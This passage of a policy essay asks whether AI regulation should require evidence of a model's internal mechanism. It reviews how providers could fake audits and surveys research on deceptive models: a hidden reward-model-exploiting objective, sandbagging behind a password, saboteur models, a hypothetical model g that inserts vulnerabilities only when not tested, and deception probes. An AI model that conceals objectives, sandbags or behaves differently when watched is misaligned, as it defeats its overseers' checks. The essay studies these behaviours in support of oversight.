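For a small model with a single purpose, premise 5 holds if the provider builds the model around its mechanism. The fluid detector has one behaviour and a bounded kind of input, and its wiring shows that its answer depends only on the two angles. The part that measures the angles is still unexplained, but radiologists can check its measurements directly, which they couldn't do with a bare diagnosis. On the assumptions above, the evidence would cost about one engineer's yearly pay.

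The premise is more doubtful for a small model trained in the ordinary way. Many image classifiers have fewer than 67 million weights, so they are no larger than models that Bushnaq and colleagues have taken apart, and the method doesn't require a language model. But taking a classifier apart might reveal only that it has no mechanism a radiologist would recognise. The provider would then have paid for the analysis and still be unable to write a truthful declaration that the regulator would accept.

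Premise 5 currently fails for frontier models, mainly because of the limits of existing methods rather than cost. Shilov and colleagues could explain one layer's contribution on only about a tenth of prompts, in a model much smaller than the leading ones. Circuit tracing leaves out attention and whatever is in the error nodes, and proofs have not got far beyond a single layer. A provider with an unlimited budget could produce more graphs, but they would have the same gaps.

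It could still support narrower claims, such as that a particular group of features is involved in refusing requests for malware. Such evidence covers only one behaviour and doesn't show what else can produce or prevent a refusal. To show that, the provider would need something like the adversarial removal test at the scale of a frontier model. If that method keeps growing as fast as it did between 2025 and 2026, and agents do most of the work, this judgement could change within a few years.

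## How a provider could satisfy the rule without satisfying its purpose

Premise 6 is that the evidence remains reliable even when providers have an incentive to fake it. If a provider finds that its fluid detector relies on a mark left by the scanner, it can fix the detector or try to pass the inspection anyway. To pass without fixing it, the provider could adjust the wording of its declaration, choose a favorable analysis, alter the model's internals to look compliant, submit a different system from the one it sells, or influence the auditor.

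### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen admitted that 11 million cars worldwide had such software, known as a "defeat device".

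American law had for decades required manufacturers to declare every device that changes how the emissions controls work under particular conditions. They had to state what each device sensed and controlled, and justify any that made the controls less effective. A manufacturer that intends to cheat can leave a device off the list, though a legal note, Défense Terre's *Strengthening the Regulation of Defeat Devices in the European Union* (2016), praises the rule for leaving manufacturers "no wiggle room". Researchers at West Virginia University raised doubts about the cars before the agency that had certified them did, according to a trade-press report, EHS Today's *EPA* (2015).

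Regulators then changed both the tests and what manufacturers had to declare. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes the changes in Europe. Since May 2016, manufacturers have had to declare their normal emissions strategy and every auxiliary one, and an undeclared strategy discovered later counts as a breach. The EU also introduced a test on public roads, required checks on cars already in use, let third parties run tests, and gave the European Commission power to withdraw approvals and impose penalties. A 2023 EU regulation added an indicator in the car that shows when an auxiliary strategy is active.

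The road test seems to have helped. Diesel cars built to the two previous standards emitted about 800 and 450 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on average. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel vehicle had met a limit of 168 milligrams per kilometre in the road test. But the test doesn't cover temperatures below −7 °C or aggressive driving, and the European Court of Auditors warns that manufacturers may design cars to do well only under the conditions it covers.

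The Volkswagen case is partly an argument for better behavioural evidence, because tests in conditions the manufacturer didn't control could expose the cheating without anyone reading the software. The declaration helps later, because once a manufacturer has had to declare every strategy, the regulator can penalise an undeclared one without first settling whether it was justified.

### A declaration that fits almost anything

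A provider could declare that its software "assesses image features associated with fluid and combines them into a score". This describes a detector that measures the angle at the edge of the lung, but also one that reads the scanner's mark, if the mark happens to accompany fluid in the training images.

European carmakers had similar latitude. Défense Terre points out that the rules on describing emissions hardware ran to 18 pages, while the 2016 rules on describing emissions strategies had only two short items. Some manufacturers accused of using defeat devices disputed the meaning of "emission control system".

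The American rules offer some remedies. EPA publishes sample disclosures to show how much detail it expects, and it can withhold approval until a manufacturer has justified a suspicious device. It has also prosecuted manufacturers for withholding information that it reasonably needed, even though the information was not on any list. A regulator of learned systems could do all of this.

A regulator could test whether a provider's declaration is too vague by training a few networks to rely on shortcuts such as chest drains or scanner marks, then using the provider's own test to check them against the declaration. If these networks passed, the declaration or the test would be too loose.

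A precise declaration can still leave something out. "The software measures the angle at the edge of each lung" may be true of a detector that also reads the scanner's mark. The regulator should therefore make the provider declare that the output depends on nothing else. That declaration would be false if the detector also read the mark, but it is hard to check in a network that the provider didn't build around the declared mechanism.

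### Filing the favourable analysis

Mahale's results suggest that honest analysts can reach different findings about the same model, so a dishonest provider could pick the finding it prefers. Suppose only 10% of the defensible settings make the fluid detector appear to work as declared. A provider that tries 22 settings at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.9²²). It could also search through alignment maps for a parasite feature that matches its declaration.

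*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of selection in an older form of explanation. A *counterfactual explanation* tells someone what would have changed a decision. In the paper's fictional example, a bank tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that it would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. It doesn't tell her that it would also have accepted her if she had been a man.

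The researchers tested whether an auditor could detect this by comparing an ordinary search for explanations with one that could not change sensitive features such as sex. They ran 100 pairs of searches with different random seeds. In 25 pairs, the restricted search gave explanations that changed fewer features on average, which made them look better by a standard measure of quality. The choice of random seed often affected the results more than the censorship did.

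Checking more cases helped. In one test, the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoided sensitive features. An auditor who checked the explanations given to the first ten people would have found nothing wrong, but for eight of the first 100, the provider's explanation was worse than an available alternative.

Rerunning the provider's analysis shows only that the provider could have obtained the result it filed. The provider may have obtained 21 others without reporting them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the choices in advance, for example with declared seeds and standard procedures for each field.

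An analysis plan filed in advance is weak protection if the provider writes it, because the provider can run the whole analysis in private, find the settings that work and then file them as its plan. Medical researchers who register a trial can't do this, because nobody has treated the patients yet. To prevent it, the regulator should choose the seeds, settings and images only after the provider has handed over the final weights.

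The images matter because a provider can also choose which data to submit. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work in which a curated sample made a biased system look fair while staying close to the original data. A provider could similarly submit only scans on which the scanner's mark and the angle agree.

### A tidy structure that does no work

A more ambitious provider could change the model itself. Seth and Sankarapu warn that it could train the model to contain a neat circuit, or a representation that a probe reads easily, even though the model uses neither to produce its answers. The inspector would find the declared angle in the declared neurons, but the scanner's mark would determine the answer.

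Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how easily a similar test of explanations could fail. They used models that judge whether a film review is positive, with explanations that highlight the words behind each judgement. One common test deletes the highlighted words and measures how far the model's confidence falls. If a model is 70% sure that a review is positive, and 40% sure after the deletion, the explanation scores 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

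The researchers added a program that recognised reviews with words missing and changed the model's confidence only on those reviews. The predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same, but the average score for one explanation method rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for explanations that highlighted random words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best ordinary method scored without the program.

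LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, alter an input in many ways and observe how the output changes. Because the altered inputs didn't resemble real data, researchers could build models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the altered inputs. The explanations therefore looked fair. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that such deception remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations made afterwards instead of inspecting the model directly.

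That result favours mechanism-level evidence, but it doesn't show that direct inspection is safe. Researchers have also shown that a model's internals can come to mislead the people inspecting them. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* lists adversarial evasion as one way an audit of a model's internals can fail.

Ablation is the most direct way to expose a structure that the system doesn't use. Suppose the detector finds 90% of the scans with fluid, and still finds 88% after the inspector removes the part that supposedly measures the angle. The detector probably relies mostly on something else. This result needs careful interpretation because networks can compensate for missing parts, as Llama did. The inspector should therefore also test the declared mechanism with everything else removed. If the detector then fails, the declaration is at least incomplete.

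An ablation only shows what the model relied on for the inputs the inspector used. A detector could rely on the angle for ordinary test scans and on something else for scans from a particular hospital. Some of the test scans should therefore come from hospitals where the software is already in use, and the provider shouldn't know which.

Combining several kinds of evidence makes this gaming harder. Seth and Sankarapu propose a probe, an intervention on the activations, and a comparison of the model before and after training to see whether the structure appeared when the behaviour did. A structure added only to satisfy the rule might pass the probe but fail the other two. However, a provider that knows the tests can prepare for all three. The tests are also less independent than they look if they all rely on the same wrong assumption about where the model stores its information.

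### Inspecting one system and selling another

An accurate analysis of a model that implements the declared mechanism is useless if customers get a different model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case in which a company changed what its regulator would see. Japanese regulators were looking for scam advertisements in Meta's public ad library. According to a 2025 Reuters investigation, Meta monitored which keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads it found, so the library looked cleaner to them than it was.

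When the provider runs the model and reports the answers, it may need to falsify very few of them. Suppose a regulator compares how often a lender approves applicants from two groups, and allows a gap of at most ε between the two rates. If the real gap is d and the smaller group has n applicants, the number of answers m that the lender must change is at least

m ≥ (d − ε) × n.

If two groups of 200 have a real gap of 11 percentage points and the limit is 10, a provider can pass by changing two of the 400 answers (0.01 × 200 = 2).

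The auditor could include some applicants for whom it already knows the model's real answers. If it includes 20 and the lender can't tell which they are, the chance of catching at least one changed answer is 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 10%. An inspector who let a provider run the swaps and report the results would have the same difficulty whenever the real result was close to the pass mark.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of questions. The lender might have to answer 4,000 questions, of which the auditor would read only 400, with cryptography concealing which ones. To reduce the gap by one percentage point across the whole set, the lender would have to change at least 20 answers instead of two. It would have to change more to be confident that the gap had also shrunk that much in the hidden sample. They prove that hiding the audit set forces a deceptive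 provider to falsify substantially more answers, which makes the provider easier to catch. The lender could still give honest answers from a model that it doesn't use for real customers.

A *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file, can help with that. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code. The inspector records the hash of the weights it examined and later compares it with the hash of the weights in use. If a fluid detector is installed on a hospital's own computer, an inspector could compute the second hash there.

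This is harder when the model runs on the provider's servers, because the provider could report the right hash and run different weights. Secure hardware can certify which weights it is running, but the regulator has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Seth and Sankarapu add that current secure hardware can't run the largest models without prohibitive overhead. A *zero-knowledge proof* can also show that an output came from particular weights, without revealing them, but it requires the provider's cooperation and may take a lot of computing.

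The hash of the weights also doesn't cover the software around them. A provider could leave the weights alone and change the threshold for flagging a scan, or add a program that overrides the network. The hash should therefore cover this software too, and the provider should report changes. The European Commission proposed a similar duty for cars in 2025, in a draft annex to the next emissions standard. It would require manufacturers to disclose software updates that affect the integrity of data on matters such as fuel consumption and battery durability.

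### An auditor with reasons to be lenient

If the provider chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor may be under pressure to be lenient, because a strict auditor may not get the next contract. Boeing staff who did certification work on the 737 MAX were under similar pressure.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Economists including Esther Duflo tested a remedy at some of the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

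A regulator could assign and pay interpretability auditors in the same way. But a second team would find it harder to confirm a claim about a network than to remeasure a chimney. The regulator would also have few auditors to choose from, and many of them might hope to work for the companies they inspect.

Public authorities can be lenient too. By February 2019, no EU member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaching the vehicle approval rules, although some had imposed fines under commercial or consumer law. The European Court of Auditors reports that the Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom for not penalising Volkswagen.

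One safeguard is to let outsiders check whether the software follows its declared mechanism. In 2018, the EU removed a confidentiality clause that had covered carmakers' declared emissions strategies. ClientEarth's *European Commission legal analysis on the obligation to disclose to the public* describes some member states' objections that the documents might contain trade secrets. Publishing a declared mechanism would raise the same objection, but it would let hospitals and independent researchers look for scans on which the software does not follow it.

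### What each counter-measure leaves open

| Counter-measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator sets the pass mark and chooses secret test images | Easy images and lenient pass marks | Shortcuts that the regulator didn't think to test |
| Analysis plan fixed in advance | Choosing a method after seeing the official results | Private rehearsals, if the provider writes the plan |
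| Several kinds of evidence | A structure built to satisfy one tool | A model trained to satisfy all of them |
| Removing the declared mechanism | A structure that does no work on the test inputs | Different behaviour on other inputs |
| Hash of the deployed weights | Substituting another model | Changes to the surrounding software |
| Repeat audits | Unreported changes after approval | Preparation, if the provider knows when they will happen |
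| Penalties for false declarations | Lies that someone is likely to discover | Vague declarations and honest mistakes |

Penalties depend on the other measures, because a provider that compares costs and benefits will lie if

gain from lying > chance of discovery × penalty.

If the chance of discovery is 10%, the penalty has to be at least ten times the gain to deter cheating. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, on top of other settlements. Few providers of medical software could pay such sums, so a regulator would have to rely more on raising their chance of discovery.

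Heavy penalties could also deter honest providers, since even a true declaration can fail the test. A provider that fails without concealing anything should lose its approval at most. The regulator could reserve large fines for concealment, such as withholding unfavourable analyses or supplying the wrong weights. It would have to require providers to keep records of their analyses, because concealment would otherwise be hard to prove.

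Repeat audits work best if the provider can't predict them. In Europe's new system for cars, testers can take a vehicle already on the road and drive it under conditions that the official test doesn't cover. An auditor of the fluid detector could similarly copy the installed software from a hospital without warning and repeat the swaps and ablations on that hospital's recent scans.

### Training against the researchers' tools

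The rule could also make probes and circuit analysis less useful to safety researchers, who use them to look for problems that a provider may not know about or admit. Their findings are informative largely because nobody trained the model to produce them. If a good probe score became a condition of sale, providers would have a reason to train for it. A provider that didn't might still train ten versions of a model and keep the one that scored best, which would weaken the evidence in a similar way.

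A ban on using internal measurements in training would go too far, because training with swaps is one of the more promising ways for an honest provider to comply. The regulator could instead allow such measurements but require the provider to disclose every one it used to train or select the model. Inspectors would then give more weight to tests that the provider hadn't used.

Those tests would be hard to keep secret from the largest companies. Anthropic developed the best-known method of circuit tracing, so a regulator could hardly surprise it with that method. Providers would also gradually learn any secret test that a regulator reused on them.

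This danger is still a prediction, since no regulator has imposed such a rule. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that any verification protocol creates pressure to optimise for it, and they want future standards to treat resistance to gaming as a central requirement. The harm would be small for fluid detectors, because nobody is using probes to check them for hidden objectives. It would be much greater for frontier models, where researchers want to use the same tools to detect deception. Premise 5 already fails for those models, so a pass-or-fail rule would lose little by excluding them, and excluding them would help protect the tools.

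Premise 6 is plausible for a small system built around its mechanism if the regulator holds the weights, chooses the tests and can check the installed copy. Under those conditions, the network's wiring rules out many hidden routes. The premise fails if the provider runs the analysis and files only the result. No one has shown that the evidence would be reliable for a large model whose provider is determined to deceive. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes resistance to advanced manipulation as an open problem even in fairness audits, where the question is much simpler than how a model works.

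## What evidence about mechanism adds to tests and oversight

Even if no provider could fake evidence about mechanism, it would be worth requiring only if it showed something that tests can't. Premise 7 is that it does. This is easiest to defend for a model that behaves differently when it is being tested, and harder for software whose mistakes anyone can see.

### What test results can't rule out

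Suppose a regulator tests two coding assistants, one that never inserts vulnerabilities into code and one that inserts them only when nothing in the prompt suggests a test. Both give the same answers to every prompt in the test set, so any verdict based on the answers alone must be the same for both models and wrong about one of them. Seth and Sankarapu base their case for mechanism-level evidence on this point. The two models have different weights, so an inspector who can examine the weights has a chance of telling the models apart.

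The argument assumes that g recognises every test, in which case running more tests doesn't help. If g misses one test in 1,000, at random, then 3,000 tests have about a 95% chance of catching it. Real models are somewhere between these two cases. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing.

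Seth and Sankarapu sort the claims that a provider might make according to whether tests can support them:

| Claim | Are tests enough? | Is evidence from the internals needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within a stated bound | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

The first row slightly overstates what tests can show, since a bound on errors holds only for conditions like those the tester sampled. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds that test data can reinforce a bias from the training data.

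In the last two rows, "needed" doesn't mean "sufficient". An inspector who finds no hidden objective in the weights may have looked in the wrong place. To show that no hidden objective exists, the inspector would need an account of nearly everything the model computes, and nobody has that for a large model.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can measure how much it helps to have access to a model's internals by planting a secret in the model and asking other people to find it. In 2025 Anthropic did this with a model it had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the objective in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and have released a replica of the model.

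Four teams investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of them had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

This result supports premise 7 less than it first appears to, because the winning teams had access to both the model's weights and its training data. They might have found the objective by reading the data, without learning anything from the weights. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later version in which an AI agent played the investigator. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to its success. A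 regulator could demand the training data without asking anyone to declare a mechanism.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the model not to admit to it. An AI investigator then tried to identify each model's behaviour using ordinary conversation and one extra tool at a time. It had 16 attempts per model with each tool and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

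The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. The best tool, which did not use the internals, raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.8 points on the hardest group. No tool of either kind helped much with the hardest group.

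One behaviour shows that access to internals can help without being necessary. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user mentioned specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 attempts when it could only talk to the models. When it could also see which features were active, it noticed several about regulation, asked about them, and succeeded in eight attempts. Two of the tools that used only the models' outputs succeeded in 15.

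However, AuditBench doesn't refute the argument about f and g. Its models don't admit to their behaviours, but they still display them in response to the right question, whether or not they are being tested. The benchmark measures how quickly an investigator can find behaviour that tests can reveal.

The same is true of an experiment on Anthropic's pre-release audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the models. Using only behavioural evidence, a researcher who reviewed the results correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated tester's own summaries exposed just one of the three saboteurs, because clear examples got lost among thousands of transcripts. But nobody had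 trained the saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal.

Seth and Sankarapu write that they would substantially revise their position if tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release. One success against models that weren't hiding anything is far from meeting that condition.

### A model that imitated a weaker one

The closest experiment to the case of f and g comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify which ones did.

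One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, was a large model that imitated a much smaller one unless the prompt contained a password. Its mistakes therefore resembled those of a model that really was weak. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read its answers, try different prompts and apply deception probes to its activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to release.

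The probes had done better than the auditors. They correctly indicated deception in a sandbagging model, but they also gave false alarms, because the other team had trained some models to overuse double negatives, a harmless habit that set off the probes. The auditors had no way to check which alarms were right, so they largely ignored the probes, and the correct evidence from the sandbagging model's internals didn't help them.

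The most effective method was to train each model briefly on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the sandbagging models to full performance. This requires access to the weights, but the evidence is behavioural, since the auditors test the model again and compare the scores without having to know how it was hiding its ability.

Harmless models sometimes improved too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, because it can use the higher score either way. But Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform because of goals they acquired in training.

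### What a deception probe detects

Probes have produced the strongest results for detecting deception from a model's internals. Seth and Sankarapu report experiments by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) in which probes distinguished honest from deceptive answers with scores of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

A 1% rate of false alarms can be too high if deception is rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches at least 95 of those, but it also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 is correct. That may be acceptable if a person or another model can check each alarm with little effort, but an alarm alone isn't enough to conclude that the model was deceptive.

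It is also unclear what the probes are detecting. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has the examples needed to find out. Safety researchers worry about strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false. To validate a detector, they need answers that they can confidently label as strategic deception, but a model that misleads someone merely by repeating a trained response may behave the same way.

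Researchers usually get a model to lie by giving it a role, which makes the labels even less certain. In one popular scenario, also used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an illegal tip and is then questioned by its manager. If it denies having had the tip, it may be deceiving someone or just playing its role. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar scenario about a secret service agent, the model added descriptions of its posture and steady voice to its lie, as a novelist might. A probe could score 0.999 on such examples by detecting fiction rather than deception.

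DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, found a related problem with features that software had labelled "deception". These features rarely activated when models lied to achieve a goal, and altering more than 100 of them didn't stop the lying. In the trading scenario, however, the overall pattern of unlabelled features separated deceptive answers from compliant ones, so a detector can work even if nobody can say what it responds to.

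A probe of this kind is much weaker evidence than a declared mechanism with successful swaps, because it doesn't show how the model came to deceive, or that the model has no other way of doing so. It may still be useful as an alarm, just as a smoke detector is useful to people who don't know what started the fire. But that gives little support to a rule requiring providers to prove how their models work.

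### The surgeon's licence

Konrad and colleagues doubt that regulators should make such proof a condition of use. They accept that evidence about internals is valuable, but they call treating it as decisive the "open-box fallacy". Societies license surgeons without a theory of how a surgeon's brain reaches each decision, relying instead on examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability for malpractice and the power to withdraw the licence.

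On this view a regulator should license a particular use of an AI system, and only if the use has all six of these safeguards:

| Safeguard | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| A defined scope | The same model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one |
| Independent checks | The provider's own evidence may be incomplete or biased |
| Monitoring | Performance can change after release |
| An accountable party | Someone has to answer for any harm |
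| A way to appeal | The people affected notice errors that evaluators miss |
| Revocation | New evidence should be able to end the use |

Strength in one of the six can't make up for the absence of another, so a fully explained fluid detector would fail if nobody monitored its performance after the hospital bought new scanners. This seems right, and a proof of mechanism provides only part of the second. Konrad and colleagues support the first with a field experiment on consultants. AI improved their work on many tasks, but on one task beyond its ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

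The comparison with surgeons is weaker in two places, the first being that software can be copied. Suppose a flaw causes harm once in every 100,000 uses. A surgeon who performs 300 operations a year would encounter it about once in 333 years, while a chatbot with ten million such uses a day would cause harm about 100 times on the first day. Copying also has advantages. Monitoring would reveal within days a flaw too rare to show in any surgeon's record, and a provider that runs the model on its own servers can correct every copy at once, though it can't correct weights that other people have downloaded. Copying therefore makes fast monitoring and revocation more important, but it isn't reason alone to require evidence about mechanism.

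The examination is the other weak point. Surgeons also know when they are being examined, but surgical skill is hard to fake, and few people could keep up an act through years of supervised practice. Examiners also know a good deal about what motivates other people but far less about a model, and model g could pass every examination. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that a model can compromise its evaluators if it recognises tests, and they propose using several independent evaluators, but that wouldn't help if the model recognised all of them.

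Monitoring real use is a better answer, because g can't do harm there without leaving something for a monitor to find. This works when the harm is visible, limited and frequent enough to stop in time, but not when nobody recognises the harm, as with a well-hidden vulnerability in code, or when the first failure is a catastrophe. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting the internals plausibly gives the most direct signal of deceptive objectives, and they say inspection is necessary wherever it gives the only reliable one.

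The two papers' positions are thus closer than their titles suggest. Seth and Sankarapu consider tests adequate for many ordinary claims and don't think interpretability is mature enough to replace tests for the rest. Neither paper proposes requiring every provider to prove a declared mechanism.

### The clinical model that missed hazards

Konrad and colleagues support their argument with a medical experiment that seems to show that understanding a model's internals doesn't help anyone correct it. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave language models 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, recommended urgent action for 65 of the 144, or 45.1%. A probe trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with a score of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract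 the first figure from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

The gap between the probe and Qwen is smaller than that. The two figures measure different things, since 45.1% is the share of hazards that Qwen caught, while 0.982 describes how well the probe ranked all the messages. Accuracy calculated from the paper's figures is about 96% for the probe and 70% for Qwen. The researchers also scored Qwen's answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed answers that told a care coordinator to contact the patient's doctor. With a better search, Qwen caught 105 of the 144 hazards, and the gap fell to 25 points by Basu and colleagues' method.

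It isn't clear that Qwen "knew" about the hazards, either. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so it may have been picking up telling words in the messages. This would have been easier because doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that recognised only who had written a message would score about 0.83. Running the same probe on a network with random weights would help to show how much of the 0.98 depended on Qwen's training.

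Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the mistakes by altering activations. Their best method fixed 19 of the 79 hazards Qwen had missed but made it miss four of the 65 it had caught. Altering hazard-associated features in one layer changed nothing. Konrad and colleagues conclude that understanding doesn't imply control.

The experiment is a good reason for a rule about declared mechanisms to require interventions as well as probes. Suppose the provider had declared that Qwen detects a hazard internally and then bases its recommendation on it. The probe alone would have supported that declaration, but the interventions count against it, because changing the supposed representation of a hazard rarely changed the recommendation.

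The makers of Steerling-8B, the second model in the study, built it with a concept bottleneck of 33,732 medical concepts. But 99.92% of the concept activations were close to zero, and changing the concepts linked to hazards had no more effect than changing random ones. Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contributed a negligible amount to the model's overall representation. An inspector should therefore check that a bottleneck is the only route to the answer rather than rely on the provider's label.

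Ordinary tests had already shown that Qwen was unfit for the job, because it missed more than a quarter of the hazards even on the more lenient count. Evidence about its internals might help an engineer find out why it missed them, but a regulator could have refused approval without that evidence.

### Failures that nobody can list

Seth and Sankarapu argue that aviation regulation works partly because physics limits what can go wrong. For example, engineers know how much gas is in a cargo hold's fire extinguisher and how large the hold is, so they can work out the worst that each failure could do. Seth and Sankarapu are replying to defenders of testing, who often cite aviation because its regulators approve software without needing to understand anything as strange as a language model.

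The reply is sound, but physics is only part of the explanation. Boeing misjudged a hazard on the 737 MAX that depended on how pilots would react, which no physical law determines. Aviation also has a fairly complete list of the software's possible outputs, and engineers try carefully to work out the consequences of each.

The fluid detector is similar in that it either flags a scan or doesn't, and a hospital can work out what happens to a patient when it is wrong. Only the shortcuts behind its mistakes are hard to list. A declared mechanism helps with this because, if the provider can show that the answer depends only on the angles at the edges of the lungs, an inspector doesn't have to think of every mark a scanner might leave on the image.

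A chatbot can output any text, and an AI agent can take any action its tools allow. Nobody can list all the ways they might cause harm, so nobody can write a complete set of requirements for a trace to start from. This is a serious problem for testing, and also a problem for a declared mechanism, because a provider could prove how its model refuses requests for malware and learn nothing about a danger it had never considered. The comparison with avionics therefore helps least with the systems that are hardest to test.

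### Judging the premise claim by claim

| Claim | What tests can show | What the internals can add at present |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds 90% of scans with fluid | The rate, in hospitals like those sampled | Nothing that a regulator needs |
| The detector ignores the scanner's mark | Whether adding or removing the mark changes the answer | In a design with a true bottleneck, that only the measured angles affect the answer |
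| A chatbot is unable to write malware | That it failed on the prompts tried, before and after further training | A hint that it is hiding an ability |
| A chatbot has no hidden objective | Very little, if it recognises tests | Possibly a sign of an objective, but no proof that there isn't one |

Premise 7 fails for the first claim but holds for the second if the provider has built the network around the declared mechanism and checked the measured angles against radiologists' measurements. The second claim is a claim of absence that a provider can support today, and supporting it is more useful than testing for one shortcut at a time.

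For the third claim, access to the weights is more useful than an explanation of them, because further training can bring out an ability that ordinary prompts don't. A declared mechanism would be harder to produce and probably less informative to a regulator.

Tests are weakest on the fourth claim, and the argument for looking inside the model is strongest there, but the available methods can only show that a hidden objective is present, not that one is absent. A regulator has good reason to delay a release and investigate if a probe and an intervention both point to a hidden objective, but learns little if neither finds anything, because the methods leave most of a large model unexplained. Premise 7 is true in principle for such models, but no provider could yet comply with a rule that required proof of absence.

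## What the law asks now and how a rule could be written

In the United States, a lender that rejects an applicant has to give the reasons. In the European Union, providers of high-risk AI systems will soon have to file a description of how their systems work. Neither law requires proof that a system's internals implement a declared mechanism, although both concern how the system reaches its outputs.

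### The EU's AI Act

Many of the AI Act's requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, and medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The provider must file technical documentation, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what it must contain. Point 2(b) requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise and "the relevance of the different parameters".

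The maker of the fluid detector could write that a neural network turns each X-ray into a score, that training reduced its errors on labelled scans, and that the software flags any score above 0.5. That description would be true whether the detector measured the angle at the edge of the lung or read a mark left by the scanner. Annex IV does not require the maker to support the description with evidence from the weights, even though a strict inspector might argue that the "general logic" ought to include the angle, or that describing the relevance of the parameters means explaining what the weights do.

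Article 13 requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*), where deployers are organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing the system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be, so a heatmap could be enough. A radiologist can interpret a score without knowing how the network produced it if they know that seven in ten scans with that score show fluid.

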